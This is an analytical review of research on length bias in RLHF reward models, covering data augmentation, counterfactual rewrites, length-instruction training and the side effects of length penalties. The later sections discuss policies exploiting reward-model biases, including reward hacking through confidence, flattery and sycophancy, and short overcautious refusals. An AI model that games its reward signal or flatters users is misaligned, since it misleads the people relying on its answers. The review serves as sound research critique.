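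Confidence-based truncation retrains the reward model on about half of the pairs, selected by mean confidence. Singhal and colleagues describe the version in their tables as training on low-confidence pairs. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, much less than one would expect if easy, high-confidence pairs were its main cause. On Stack it fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy dropped by more than ten points. The experiment is hard to interpret because the thresholds in the paper's formula seem to keep the pairs at both extremes and drop those in the middle, the opposite of what the paper describes.

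Two further experiments suggest that reward models also learn something useful from the easy pairs. When Singhal and colleagues removed the easy pairs from RLCD, the reward model had low confidence in nearly all its predictions, much like the one trained on WebGPT. When they removed the pairs in the middle, the pattern stayed the same.

Selecting a subset of preference pairs can also create a length imbalance. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examined methods that keep the training examples with the greatest estimated influence on a model, including TracIn and TRAK. In a pool of human comparisons, the shorter answer was preferred in 40.3% of pairs. That share was 80.6% among the 10% of pairs that TracIn selected and 45.3% among those that TRAK selected. The paper doesn't establish that this skew harmed the resulting models, but developers should check the lengths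 again after reducing a dataset.

### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

Random pairing was the only change to the data that kept accuracy at least as high as before on all three datasets. It marks the answer that the annotator rejected for one prompt as preferred over a randomly chosen answer to another prompt. If the first prompt is about bicycle pedals, even a poor answer to it is better than an excellent answer about tax law. The label is therefore nearly always right, and the reward model has to use the prompt to learn it.

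Singhal and colleagues say that the method doesn't target length, but it does partly balance the data. The preferred answers in the new pairs are the rejected answers from the original ones, and the answers they beat were winners elsewhere. If winners are 30 tokens longer on average in the original data, they are 30 tokens shorter on average in the new pairs. The researchers added 25% more pairs, which lowers the average difference to

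$$\frac{30 - 0.25 \times 30}{1.25} = 18 \text{ tokens}$$

The effect on policies was mixed. On WebGPT, answers were 40% shorter than with standard PPO and about as good. On Stack they were better but no shorter, and on RLCD they were longer and worse, even though the reward model's correlation with length had fallen by a third.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed a larger version at Google DeepMind. They built 14 new comparisons for every original pair, labeling an answer written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts as a tie. To limit the volume, they sampled half of the new comparisons at random and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model was off by at least 20 percentage points. This expanded 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but the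 expanded set was close to balanced.

Their reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The policies improved more. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, the raw win rate and the average number of characters:

| Policy | Ordinary reward model | With random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 36.9, 50.1 (3,072) | 47.7, 53.2 (1,770) |
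| Best-of-64 | 40.5, 57.6 (2,992) | 62.8, 63.0 (1,770) |
| DPO | 33.5, 41.1 (2,416) | 52.5, 43.3 (1,723) |

The raw win rate rose in every case although answers were 29% to 42% shorter, so the gains can't come from the length correction alone. The ties contributed little, since DPO still reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% without them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this form of augmentation effective.

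Training on these comparisons need not remove every effect of features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, although Liu and colleagues claim that it does. A reward model could agree with all the new labels by ranking every relevant answer above every irrelevant one and treating irrelevant answers as equal, yet still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. The correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 that remained in Singhal and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this objection. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses similar ties, explains that they teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. The paper therefore adds pairs in which a language model has improved or degraded one aspect of an answer's content.

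### Counterfactual pairs from a rewriting model

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, generate both length-matched and content-matched answers. They started with the same collection of about 700,000 pairs as Liu and colleagues and sampled 50,000 in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then edited the answers in two ways:

- **Same content, different length:** it added or removed filler, repeated or pruned sentences, paraphrased, or changed the format.
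- **Same length, different content:** it removed necessary details, changed facts, elaborated on a point, or turned figurative language into literal statements.

This produced about 945,000 edited answers. Kim and colleagues count two answers as equally long if both fall into the same one of five bins, which have boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. The bins are wide, so an answer of 45 tokens matches one of 95, and all answers above 377 tokens match each other.

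Kim and colleagues build training pairs from the edited answers. Suppose a reward model prefers a 150-token answer A to an 80-token answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about B's length without changing its meaning, which gives A′. If the reward model now prefers B to A′, its preference has flipped. When more than half of the edited versions cause a flip, they classify the original preference as length bias, as they did for 47.4% of pairs. For these pairs, they train the new reward model to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to A″, which has the same length as A but altered content. The final dataset has 412,286 pairs.

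The label on the first kind of pair is questionable. Kim and colleagues selected pairs in which the annotator had preferred the longer answer, then replaced the annotator's label with whichever answer the reward model scored higher at equal length. But if A was better because it was more complete, and A′ has the same content, then A′ should still beat B. The scorer they name, OpenLLaMA-3B, is also an odd choice. They elsewhere describe it as an unaligned base model, so its flips may not represent the bias of a trained reward model.

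The second kind of pair has a different problem, because altered content isn't always worse. In one of the paper's examples, elaboration changes "Studying improves cognitive skills" to "Reading books enhances memory and focus." An annotator could easily prefer the edited sentence.

To check the edits, Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether two answers have the same meaning. But its training labels came from the editing instructions, so every pair from the first type of edit was labeled equivalent and every pair from the second was labeled different. They then applied the classifier to the same pairs, nearly all of which it had trained on, and it accepted about 99% of them. It could find pairs that looked unusual for their type, but it could not detect an error that GPT-4o-mini made regularly.

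The reward models' results are weak. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model usually chose the longer one, with an accuracy of 24.9%. Full retraining raised this to 49.3%, which is about chance. On the first version of RewardBench, average accuracy also stayed near chance, going from 48.6% to 50.6%, while accuracy on its ordinary chat prompts fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

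The policies trained with the new reward models still did surprisingly well. PPO with the original reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 19.0% and a raw win rate of 28.5% against Llama 2 7B. With the two fully retrained reward models, the length-controlled rates were 36.1% and 37.2%, the raw rates were 30.7% and 32.6%, and answers were little more than half as long. All six runs with the new reward models had a higher raw win rate than any of the three with the original. A policy trained with ODIN wrote equally short answers but won only 11.3% of comparisons. Kim and colleagues trained the ODIN policy with different software and settings, however, so this difference may not be due to the reward models alone. It is unclear how reward models that performed at chance on preference pairs could produce better policies, so the result needs replication with a stronger reward model.

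### The rewriting model's own style

A rewriting model's unrequested changes can greatly affect the score. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o's spelling corrections alone raised a movie review's reward from −7.6 to −5.6.

In training data, such side effects can become a new shortcut. About half of Kim and colleagues' dataset consists of pairs with altered content, and in all of these the chosen answer is an original and the rejected one is GPT-4o-mini's rewrite. A reward model could fit these pairs by learning to penalize GPT-4o-mini's prose, without learning anything about content.

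Bharadwaj and colleagues face the same risk. They have GPT-4o make a rejected answer wordier and train the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the wordier version. They rewrote each answer twice when testing reward models, as Reber and colleagues recommend, but the training pairs contain only a single rewrite. After this training, the reward models' disagreement with human verdicts fell by only 3.4 percentage points for length, compared with 17.1 for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. Disagreement rose by about four points for list formatting and flattery, because the reward models had not favored these features more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected them. The data don't show how much GPT-4o's style contributed.

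Even when chosen and rejected answers have similar lengths, a model can learn to tell them apart by style instead of quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied DPO on pairs in which one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. In one such dataset, the lengths were nearly balanced, but performance after DPO was still poor. A simple classifier could tell the two models' answers apart by features such as bold text and hash marks.

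Some researchers check their rewrites more carefully. *RewardExplainer* has a judge confirm that the original chosen answer is still better in substance and that only the rewritten answer has the unwanted feature. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens a chosen answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one. The shortened answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original and, in math and code, keep every number. It could still pass these checks after losing its one important caveat. But the rewriter's style is less of a concern here, because *DynaCF* uses the shortened answer to measure how much the reward model relies on length and to adjust the weight of the original pair.

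Neither check removes that style from the text. A developer who trains on rewrites can have the same model rewrite both answers in a pair, or balance the data so that rewritten answers are chosen in half of their comparisons. The developer can then test the data with a classifier that sees only formatting and word choice. If the classifier can predict which answer in a pair was chosen, the reward model can use the same clues.

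## Stating the desired length in the instruction

Most of the methods so far have to infer how much length should count from data that doesn't record what length anyone wanted. A user or evaluator can instead put a word limit in the prompt and compare quality only among the answers that stay within it. Exceeding the limit is then a violation that a program can detect.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) argues that many requests don't specify how long the answer should be. Someone who asks about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences or several pages, depending partly on whether they will hear the answer from a voice assistant or read it on a laptop. A judge comparing a short answer with a long one has to guess which the user wanted.

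### Benchmarks with a word limit

Yuan and colleagues added a sentence to AlpacaEval's prompts that asks for an answer in a given number of words "or less". They set each limit to the length of the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large had given to the original prompt. That answer is also the baseline, so the baseline always meets the limit. They dropped three prompts that already specified a length, which left 802 for the new benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI (for "length-instructed"). MT-Bench-LI applies the same idea to the opening questions of 80 MT-Bench conversations, with three limits for each.

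If the three models wrote 180, 220 and 310 words, the limit is 180. An answer of 181 words loses automatically, but one of 175 words is compared with the baseline by a GPT-4 judge, which is given the original prompt without the limit.

The table shows AlpacaEval-LI results for several models from early 2024. The last column is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit, which equals the win rate in the comparisons that reached the judge.

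| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% |

Llama 3 70B has the highest win rate because it usually obeyed the limit, although GPT-4o did much better when it stayed within it. That ranking makes sense if an answer over the limit is useless, for instance because it won't fit on a screen, but it's harsh if the user would hardly notice five extra words. The last column isn't a perfect measure of quality either, because each model kept to the limit on a different set of prompts.

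### Preference pairs whose winner depends on the limit

To train models to follow limits, Yuan and colleagues developed Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT). They started with 3,200 preference pairs from OpenAssistant and set aside 223 in which the answers differed by less than ten words. From each remaining pair they made two new ones, by adding a loose limit that both answers meet and a tight limit that only the shorter one meets:

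| Answer the annotator chose | Limit | Chosen answer in the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Ten words above the longer answer | Longer |
| Longer | Random, between the two lengths | Shorter |
| Shorter | Ten words above the longer answer | Shorter |
| Shorter | Random, between the two lengths | Shorter |

If we treat tokens as words, the complete answer about bicycle pedals has 75 words and the short one has 25. The complete answer still wins with a limit of 85 words, but the short one wins with a limit of 50, even though it would lead the reader to tighten the left pedal. A 50-word answer could include the warning about the reversed thread, but the pair has no such answer. A model trained with these tight limits therefore learns to obey them, but not which details to keep.

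The new pairs also favor shorter answers overall. The annotator had chosen the longer answer in 1,894 of the original pairs and the shorter one in 1,083, so by the rules above, the shorter answer wins 4,060 of the 5,954 new pairs, or 68%. (The paper reports 1,083 reversed preferences, but its rules imply 1,894.) A model could learn from this to write shorter answers regardless of the limit.

Yuan and colleagues tested that possibility by shrinking the limits in steps, down to a tenth of their original size. For a Llama 2 70B model trained with ordinary DPO, the violation rate rose to almost 100%. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the loss, showed a similar trend. LIFT-DPO, the model trained with DPO on both the original and new pairs, stayed below 10% throughout, so it must have used the number in the prompt.

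The table gives the results on AlpacaEval-LI with the original limits:

| Starting model | Over the limit: before, DPO, LIFT-DPO | Win rate: before, DPO, LIFT-DPO | Win rate within the limit: DPO, LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 62.6%, 65.8%, 7.1% | 0.6%, 4.6%, 13.6% | 13.5%, 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 28.2%, 15.1%, 2.7% | 11.3%, 10.4%, 14.2% | 12.2%, 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 71.6%, 58.1%, 6.1% | 0.2%, 5.0%, 11.1% | 11.9%, 11.8% |
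| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 7.0%, 7.1%, 3.1% | 22.5%, 25.1%, 25.6% | 27.0%, 26.4% |

LIFT-DPO almost eliminated violations of the length limit. On the base models, its win rate was also more than double that of ordinary DPO, but nearly all of that gain came from obeying the limit, because the win rate within the limit hardly changed. R-DPO, which penalizes length in general, still exceeded the limit in 45.0% of its answers on the Llama 2 base model, even at its stronger setting.

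### Comparing prompts instead of answers

In LIFT's reversed pairs, a worse answer is preferred to a better one because it is shorter, and training on these pairs may teach a model to neglect content. Cai and colleagues found signs of this when they extended LIFT to instructions that ask for a given number of words "or more". In one case, a model trained with this version, LIFT-plus, met 98.75% of the length limits with answers that averaged 6.62 words.

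They also found that the prompt has surprisingly little effect on which answer ordinary reward models prefer. They trained six models on OpenAssistant comparisons, then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". The models picked the same answer as before in 88% to 92% of pairs, and the accuracy of one based on Llama 3.1 8B even rose, from 56.3% to 60.1%. Length probably accounts for much of this, since always picking the longer answer would have been right 59.8% of the time, but some answers are also better written than others, whatever the question was.

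Cai and colleagues' alternative is the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model. It keeps the answer fixed and asks which of two prompts the answer suits better:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\big)$$

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has the same form but keeps the prompt fixed and compares two answers. To create the new comparisons, Cai and colleagues add a length instruction to the original prompt. They give the preferred answer an instruction it violates, and the rejected answer an instruction it satisfies. For the bicycle question, the pairs could be:

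| Fixed answer | Prompt it suits better | Prompt it suits worse |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, 75 words | The question alone | The question with a 50-word limit |
| Short, 25 words | The question with a 50-word limit | The question alone |

If $x_v$ is the prompt whose instruction the preferred answer violates, and $x_s$ is the prompt whose instruction the rejected answer satisfies, the added loss is

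$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x_v,y^+)\big) - \lambda\ln\sigma\big(r(x_s,y^-) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two comparisons. The reward model also trains on the original pairs, from which it learns about content. Unlike LIFT, the method never labels a worse answer as better than a good one.

Both comparisons are necessary. If the data contained only violated instructions, the reward model could learn that any mention of length lowers the score. Cai and colleagues observed this when they left out the satisfied instructions, and saw a similar distortion when they left out the violated ones. On a test of length instructions, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was 33.7% in the first case and 37.2% in the second, both well below chance.

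It is less obvious why the method should reduce length bias. Suppose the reward is the sum of a score $q(x,y)$ for how well the answer suits the prompt and a bonus $b(\ell)$ for its length. In the new comparisons the answer is the same on both sides, so the bonus cancels:

$$r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y) = q(x_1,y) - q(x_2,y)$$

A reward model could fit the new pairs perfectly and prefer long answers as strongly as before, and training on the original pairs would still reinforce that preference. Cai and colleagues expect a model that has learned to check length against a request to stop using length as a proxy for quality. That may happen in practice, but the loss does not require it.

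### Results against other corrections

To measure quality without length as a clue, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once so that the preferred answer was longer and once so that it was shorter. Always picking the longer answer is therefore right exactly half the time. Twenty volunteers checked ten examples each and agreed with 90.5% of the labels.

The table compares reward models on the test. The figures for data augmentation come from an online summary of the final version of Cai and colleagues' paper. This augmentation appears to be the random pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried.

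| Base model | Ordinary | ODIN | Data augmentation | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, base | 59.1% | 56.1% | 60.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 59.3% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 55.6% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 72.4% |

The response-conditioned models lead by 5 to 12 points, but the comparison may not be fair, because Cai and colleagues may have scored these models on different data from the others. An accuracy measured on $n$ pairs has to be a multiple of $1/n$. Across the six models in the main experiment, ten of the twelve accuracies for ordinary training and ODIN fit a test of 376 pairs, but five of the six response-conditioned accuracies don't. Allowing for rounding, they fit a test of 312 pairs, as do the published accuracies on the separate test of length instructions.

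The trained policies are better evidence. Cai and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against each of three 7-billion-parameter reward models. A judge then compared each policy's answers on AlpacaEval with those of the starting model. It preferred the trained policy in fewer than half of the comparisons in all three cases: 40.3% with the ordinary reward model, 45.0% with ODIN and 49.3% with the response-conditioned one. The policies' answers had average lengths of 597, 336 and 277, respectively. The judge's prompt also rewards conciseness, so some of the response-conditioned model's lead over ODIN may come from brevity.

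For DPO, the policy needs a comparison between prompts too, but a language model gives the probability of an answer to a prompt, not of a prompt given an answer. Cai and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to replace that probability with the joint probability of prompt and answer. For the preferred answer, the margin inside the DPO loss is

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(x,y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y^+)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(x_v,y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_v,y^+)}$$

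This makes the answer more likely after the plain prompt than after the one whose instruction it violates. But a joint probability also includes the probability of the prompt. A policy could therefore increase the margin by making the sentence that states the limit less likely, without changing its answers. The pairs in which the answer follows the instruction push in the opposite direction, so they should offset some of this effect.

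Each cell gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won against its starting model when the prompts stated no length, with the average length in parentheses:

| Starting model | DPO | LIFT-plus | R-DPO | Response-conditioned DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 33.5% (517) | 31.7% (184) | 40.4% (583) | 45.4% (208) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 28.4% (261) | 25.7% (196) | 34.2% (235) | 44.6% (228) |
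| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 46.3% (436) | 40.2% (158) | 49.1% (466) | 58.1% (202) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 42.5% (248) | 47.9% (154) | 42.6% (216) | 64.3% (205) |

LIFT-plus always gave the shortest answers but did worse than ordinary DPO on three of the four models. Response-conditioned DPO did best on all four. On the instruction-tuned Qwen, its answers were almost as long as R-DPO's, so the judge's preference for concise answers can't explain much of Response-conditioned DPO's ten-point lead there. According to the same online summary, SimPO came closer to it on the instruction-tuned Llama, with 58.1%.

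### Requests without a length, and padding below the limit

Most requests state no length, and learning to follow limits doesn't give a model a better default length. On the ordinary AlpacaEval prompts, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B averaged 308 words after DPO and 285 after LIFT-DPO. The LIFT-DPO answers exceeded the limit that AlpacaEval-LI would have set 85.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for DPO. With the Llama 2 base model, answers to the ordinary MT-Bench questions grew from 189 words to 275. For the chat version of Llama 2, the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5%, while the raw rate barely changed.

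A developer can add a length instruction to every request. Anthropic used Claude 3's system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation, to request concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones. But the model then has to distinguish simple questions from complex ones, and training this skill still requires a scorer that can assess how long a good answer should be.

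An evaluator who sets a separate length limit for each prompt needs a way to choose the number. Yuan and colleagues use the shortest of three reference models' answers. With no limit in the prompt, those models averaged between 219 and 324 words, and they may have learned some of that length from biased scorers. Using the shortest answer helps only if at least one of the models was brief. If all three use 90 words or more on a question that needs ten, the limit is at least 90. The limit can also be too low if the shortest answer left out an important warning. An answer that includes the warning may then exceed the limit and lose automatically.

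The choice of length limits also affects other metrics. Yuan and colleagues moved the length-controlled win rate of one LIFT-DPO model between 23% and 29% by scaling the limits up and down. They regard this as proof that a developer can still game that metric, and argue that stating the length removes the problem. Some of the variation is probably legitimate, as with other tests of gameability.

A length limit also doesn't remove the incentive to pad. In AlpacaEval-LI, an answer that obeys the limit can't be longer than the baseline, so a judge that favors length will prefer answers close to the limit. LIFT's training data also favor longer answers within the limit. When both answers met the limit, the data kept the annotator's original choice, which was the longer answer in 64% of those pairs. With the limits in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B averaged 143 words after DPO and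 161 after LIFT-DPO, but its win rate within the limit did not improve.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asked the trained model for help with handwriting. With a limit of 20 words, it replied "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" and gave no advice. With a limit of 80, it gave three tips but used about a quarter of its 70 words to offer help and introduce them. Both replies comply with their limits. A limit of 75 words also allows both the complete and the padded answer about bicycle pedals, so a judge still has to tell them apart by their content.

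## What policies exploit after length is suppressed

A reward model that no longer rewards length may still overvalue other features, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user. A policy trained on it could then exploit those features instead, which is known as bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues tested for this by training a policy with a length penalty and measuring several other properties of its answers.

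### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork. The researchers ran GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps, sampling four answers to each prompt and cutting them off at 256 tokens. The training reward was

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, so at the strongest setting 100 tokens cost 8 points. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting.

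Each policy then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which requires short factual answers without answer choices. On TriviaQA, the policy also estimated the probability that its answer was right. A sycophancy test measured how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

| | Starting model | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
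|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

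With $\lambda = 8$, the changes in TriviaQA accuracy and all three confidence measures were statistically significant. With $\lambda = 4$, the changes were mostly in the same direction but inconclusive. MMLU accuracy held steady, and sycophancy showed no consistent trend. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Reward models tend to prefer confident answers, and hedging takes extra words, so a policy under a length penalty can increase its reward by hedging less.

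### Substitution or overcorrection

Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 with $\lambda = 8$. The gap widened mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. There is no obvious reason for the reward model to give less accurate answers higher scores.

The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of the reward model's length bias, which seems to have been slight. In the best-of-64 experiments, this reward model's within-prompt correlation with length was 0.134 on AlpacaEval and 0.022 on math problems. Without a penalty, GRPO lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token cap may have prevented further growth. A $\lambda$ of 4 returned answers to about their starting length. A $\lambda$ of 8 made them 22 tokens shorter, and accuracy clearly fell only at that setting.

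The formula for the penalty that removes the covariance between reward and length, $\alpha^* = \rho\,\mathrm{sd}(r)/\mathrm{sd}(\mathrm{len})$, gives a rough check. Suppose that answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens. With a correlation of 0.134, a penalty of 0.08 per token would be right only if their scores had a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.08 \times 50}{0.134} \approx 30$$

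For comparison, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 was about 20 for one of the Skywork models. This suggests that $\lambda = 8$ was probably much too strong, though the comparison is only a rough guide because the correlation comes from another policy's answers.

An excessive length penalty could also make responses sound more confident, even if the reward model doesn't favor confidence. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so deleting it reduces the penalty by 0.7 points when $\lambda$ is 8. If the hedge was justified, this is overcorrection, because the penalty has removed useful content.

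But Fein and colleagues added that phrase to answers and found that all five of their reward models, including the one used here, preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Because the penalty and the reward model both favored dropping hedges, the GRPO experiment can't separate their effects. Lamparth and colleagues say they didn't test whether the policy came to rely more on confidence. They suggest regressing reward on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held fixed.

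Neither explanation directly accounts for the wrong answers on TriviaQA, where the model gives only a short guess and a probability. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy with $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per policy, sampling error can't produce such a wide interval, so accuracy must have differed greatly between the four training runs. One or two bad runs may account for much of the average loss of accuracy.

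The policy may also have refused some questions or ignored the required format. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They consider refusals an unlikely explanation, partly because the grader compared answers with known correct ones, but a refusal would fail that comparison too. The published figures weakly suggest that some such failures occurred. If all measures cover the same answers, the calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. With $\lambda = 8$, the error is 0.41 but the difference is 0.43, and rounding can't fully explain the discrepancy. Some answers may have counted as wrong without stating a usable confidence, though this would probably explain only a few points of the lost accuracy.

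A more basic limitation is that the experiment didn't measure the quality of the policies' answers to ordinary prompts. Training without a penalty hadn't hurt TriviaQA accuracy, so a shorter policy had no lost accuracy to recover, and any benefit of concise answers would have gone unnoticed. This also limits a test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend for other corrections, which is to check whether any weaker version beats the uncorrected policy. If one does, the full correction was too strong. Here $\lambda = 4$ didn't beat the unpenalized policy on TriviaQA, but there was little reason to expect it to.

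Three further training runs could distinguish the explanations:

| Training reward | If the policy exploits confidence | If the penalty is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores with a penalty fitted to the within-prompt length bias | Confidence still rises | Confidence and accuracy stay near their starting values |
| Scores from a reward model edited to remove its length preference, with no penalty | Confidence still rises | Confidence and accuracy stay near their starting values |
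| Scores from a reward model edited to remove its preference for confidence, with $\lambda = 8$ | Confidence and accuracy stay near their starting values | Accuracy still falls |

The third run would be the most informative because it keeps the harmful penalty and removes only the reward for confidence. Fein and colleagues have already built a suitable edit, which removes the direction that represents hedging. After the edit, their reward models gave higher scores to direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and to hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

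### Caution and short refusals

Researchers have reported other behaviors besides overconfidence after a length penalty. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to compare policies with their starting models repeatedly during PPO training. Policies trained with ordinary PPO improved at first and then got much worse. A length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still fell in the later stages. Miao and colleagues attribute the decline to patterns that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution.

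They give examples of the caution but don't count how often it occurred with and without the penalty. The decline therefore shows that something other than length was still going wrong, but not that the penalty made the policy more cautious. The reward models learned partly from comparisons of which answers were less harmful, so an ordinary PPO policy could have become overcautious too.

Miao and colleagues' own remedy penalizes the policy when the total size of its activations shrinks through the last layer by a different amount than in the starting model. It doesn't target length or caution. They also combined this penalty with ODIN. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the combination in 67% of comparisons and ODIN alone in 8%. ODIN had evidently left room for improvement, but the extra penalty may have helped for reasons unrelated to exploitation, and the comparisons did not control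 for length.

A length correction could plausibly encourage refusals, because refusals are usually short. *Patterning in Practice* reweights preference pairs before retraining a reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the retrained model's accuracy fell by 44 points on a set of safety prompts where the better answer is the more elaborate one. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which annotators preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. Nobody trained a policy on that reward model, so the effect on a policy's refusals is unknown.

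*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* found that best-of-N selection with its corrected reward model raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by only 0.1 to 0.7 points over the original reward model. But the method targets superficial features in general, and its DPO policy wrote answers only about 4% shorter than the uncorrected policy's, so it put little pressure on length.

### Sycophancy and length

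A length penalty could also favor flattery if agreeing with someone takes fewer words than explaining why they are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this pattern in 14,375 answers by eight models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. A judge had labeled 38.7% of the answers as endorsing the poster's behavior.

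They estimated the difference in length with the regression

$$\mathrm{len} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \text{model effect} + \text{prompt effect} + \text{error}$$

where $S$ is 1 if the answer endorses the author and 0 otherwise. The model and prompt effects keep a naturally terse model, or a post that needs little discussion, from distorting the comparison. Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 108.9 to 140.0. Without the prompt effect, and with a simpler adjustment for the model, the difference was 73.3 characters.

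At about 4.5 characters per token, 124.5 characters is 28 tokens, so a $\lambda$ of 8 would give an endorsing answer an advantage of about 2.2 points.

The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models also gave a one-word verdict on each post in a separate request, and their answers were about the same length whether or not the verdict cleared the post's author. The difference was 15 characters, with an interval that just included zero. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72.1% of answers. The endorsement label describes the text of the answer more directly, since the verdict was requested separately.

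These are observations of existing models, and the GRPO experiment found no reliable increase in sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model already gave in so often that there was little room for an increase, but the unpenalized policies abandoned 58% of their correct answers, which left plenty of room. A better explanation may be that the experiment tested whether policies abandon facts under pressure, which doesn't necessarily save words, although endorsing someone's behavior apparently does.

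Suppressing length might also reduce sycophancy in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also made the other worse. A developer therefore can't predict the side effect just from knowing that the two features are correlated in some setting, and has to measure it in the trained policy.

### Corrections without an obvious new exploit

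The best evidence against inevitable substitution comes from *BiasReducer*, the output-layer edit by Liu and colleagues that curbed the growth of answers in GRPO without lowering their rated quality. A judge also checked 100 answers from each policy for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy:

| Policy | Unnecessarily verbose: before training, original reward, edited reward | Sycophantic: before training, original reward, edited reward |
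|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53%, 74%, 58% | 6%, 8%, 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66%, 70%, 55% | 6%, 11%, 3% |

The judge's definition of verbosity included repetition, filler and restating the question, so these policies didn't compensate for shorter answers by padding them more. Sycophancy also fell, but only by four and eight answers out of 100.

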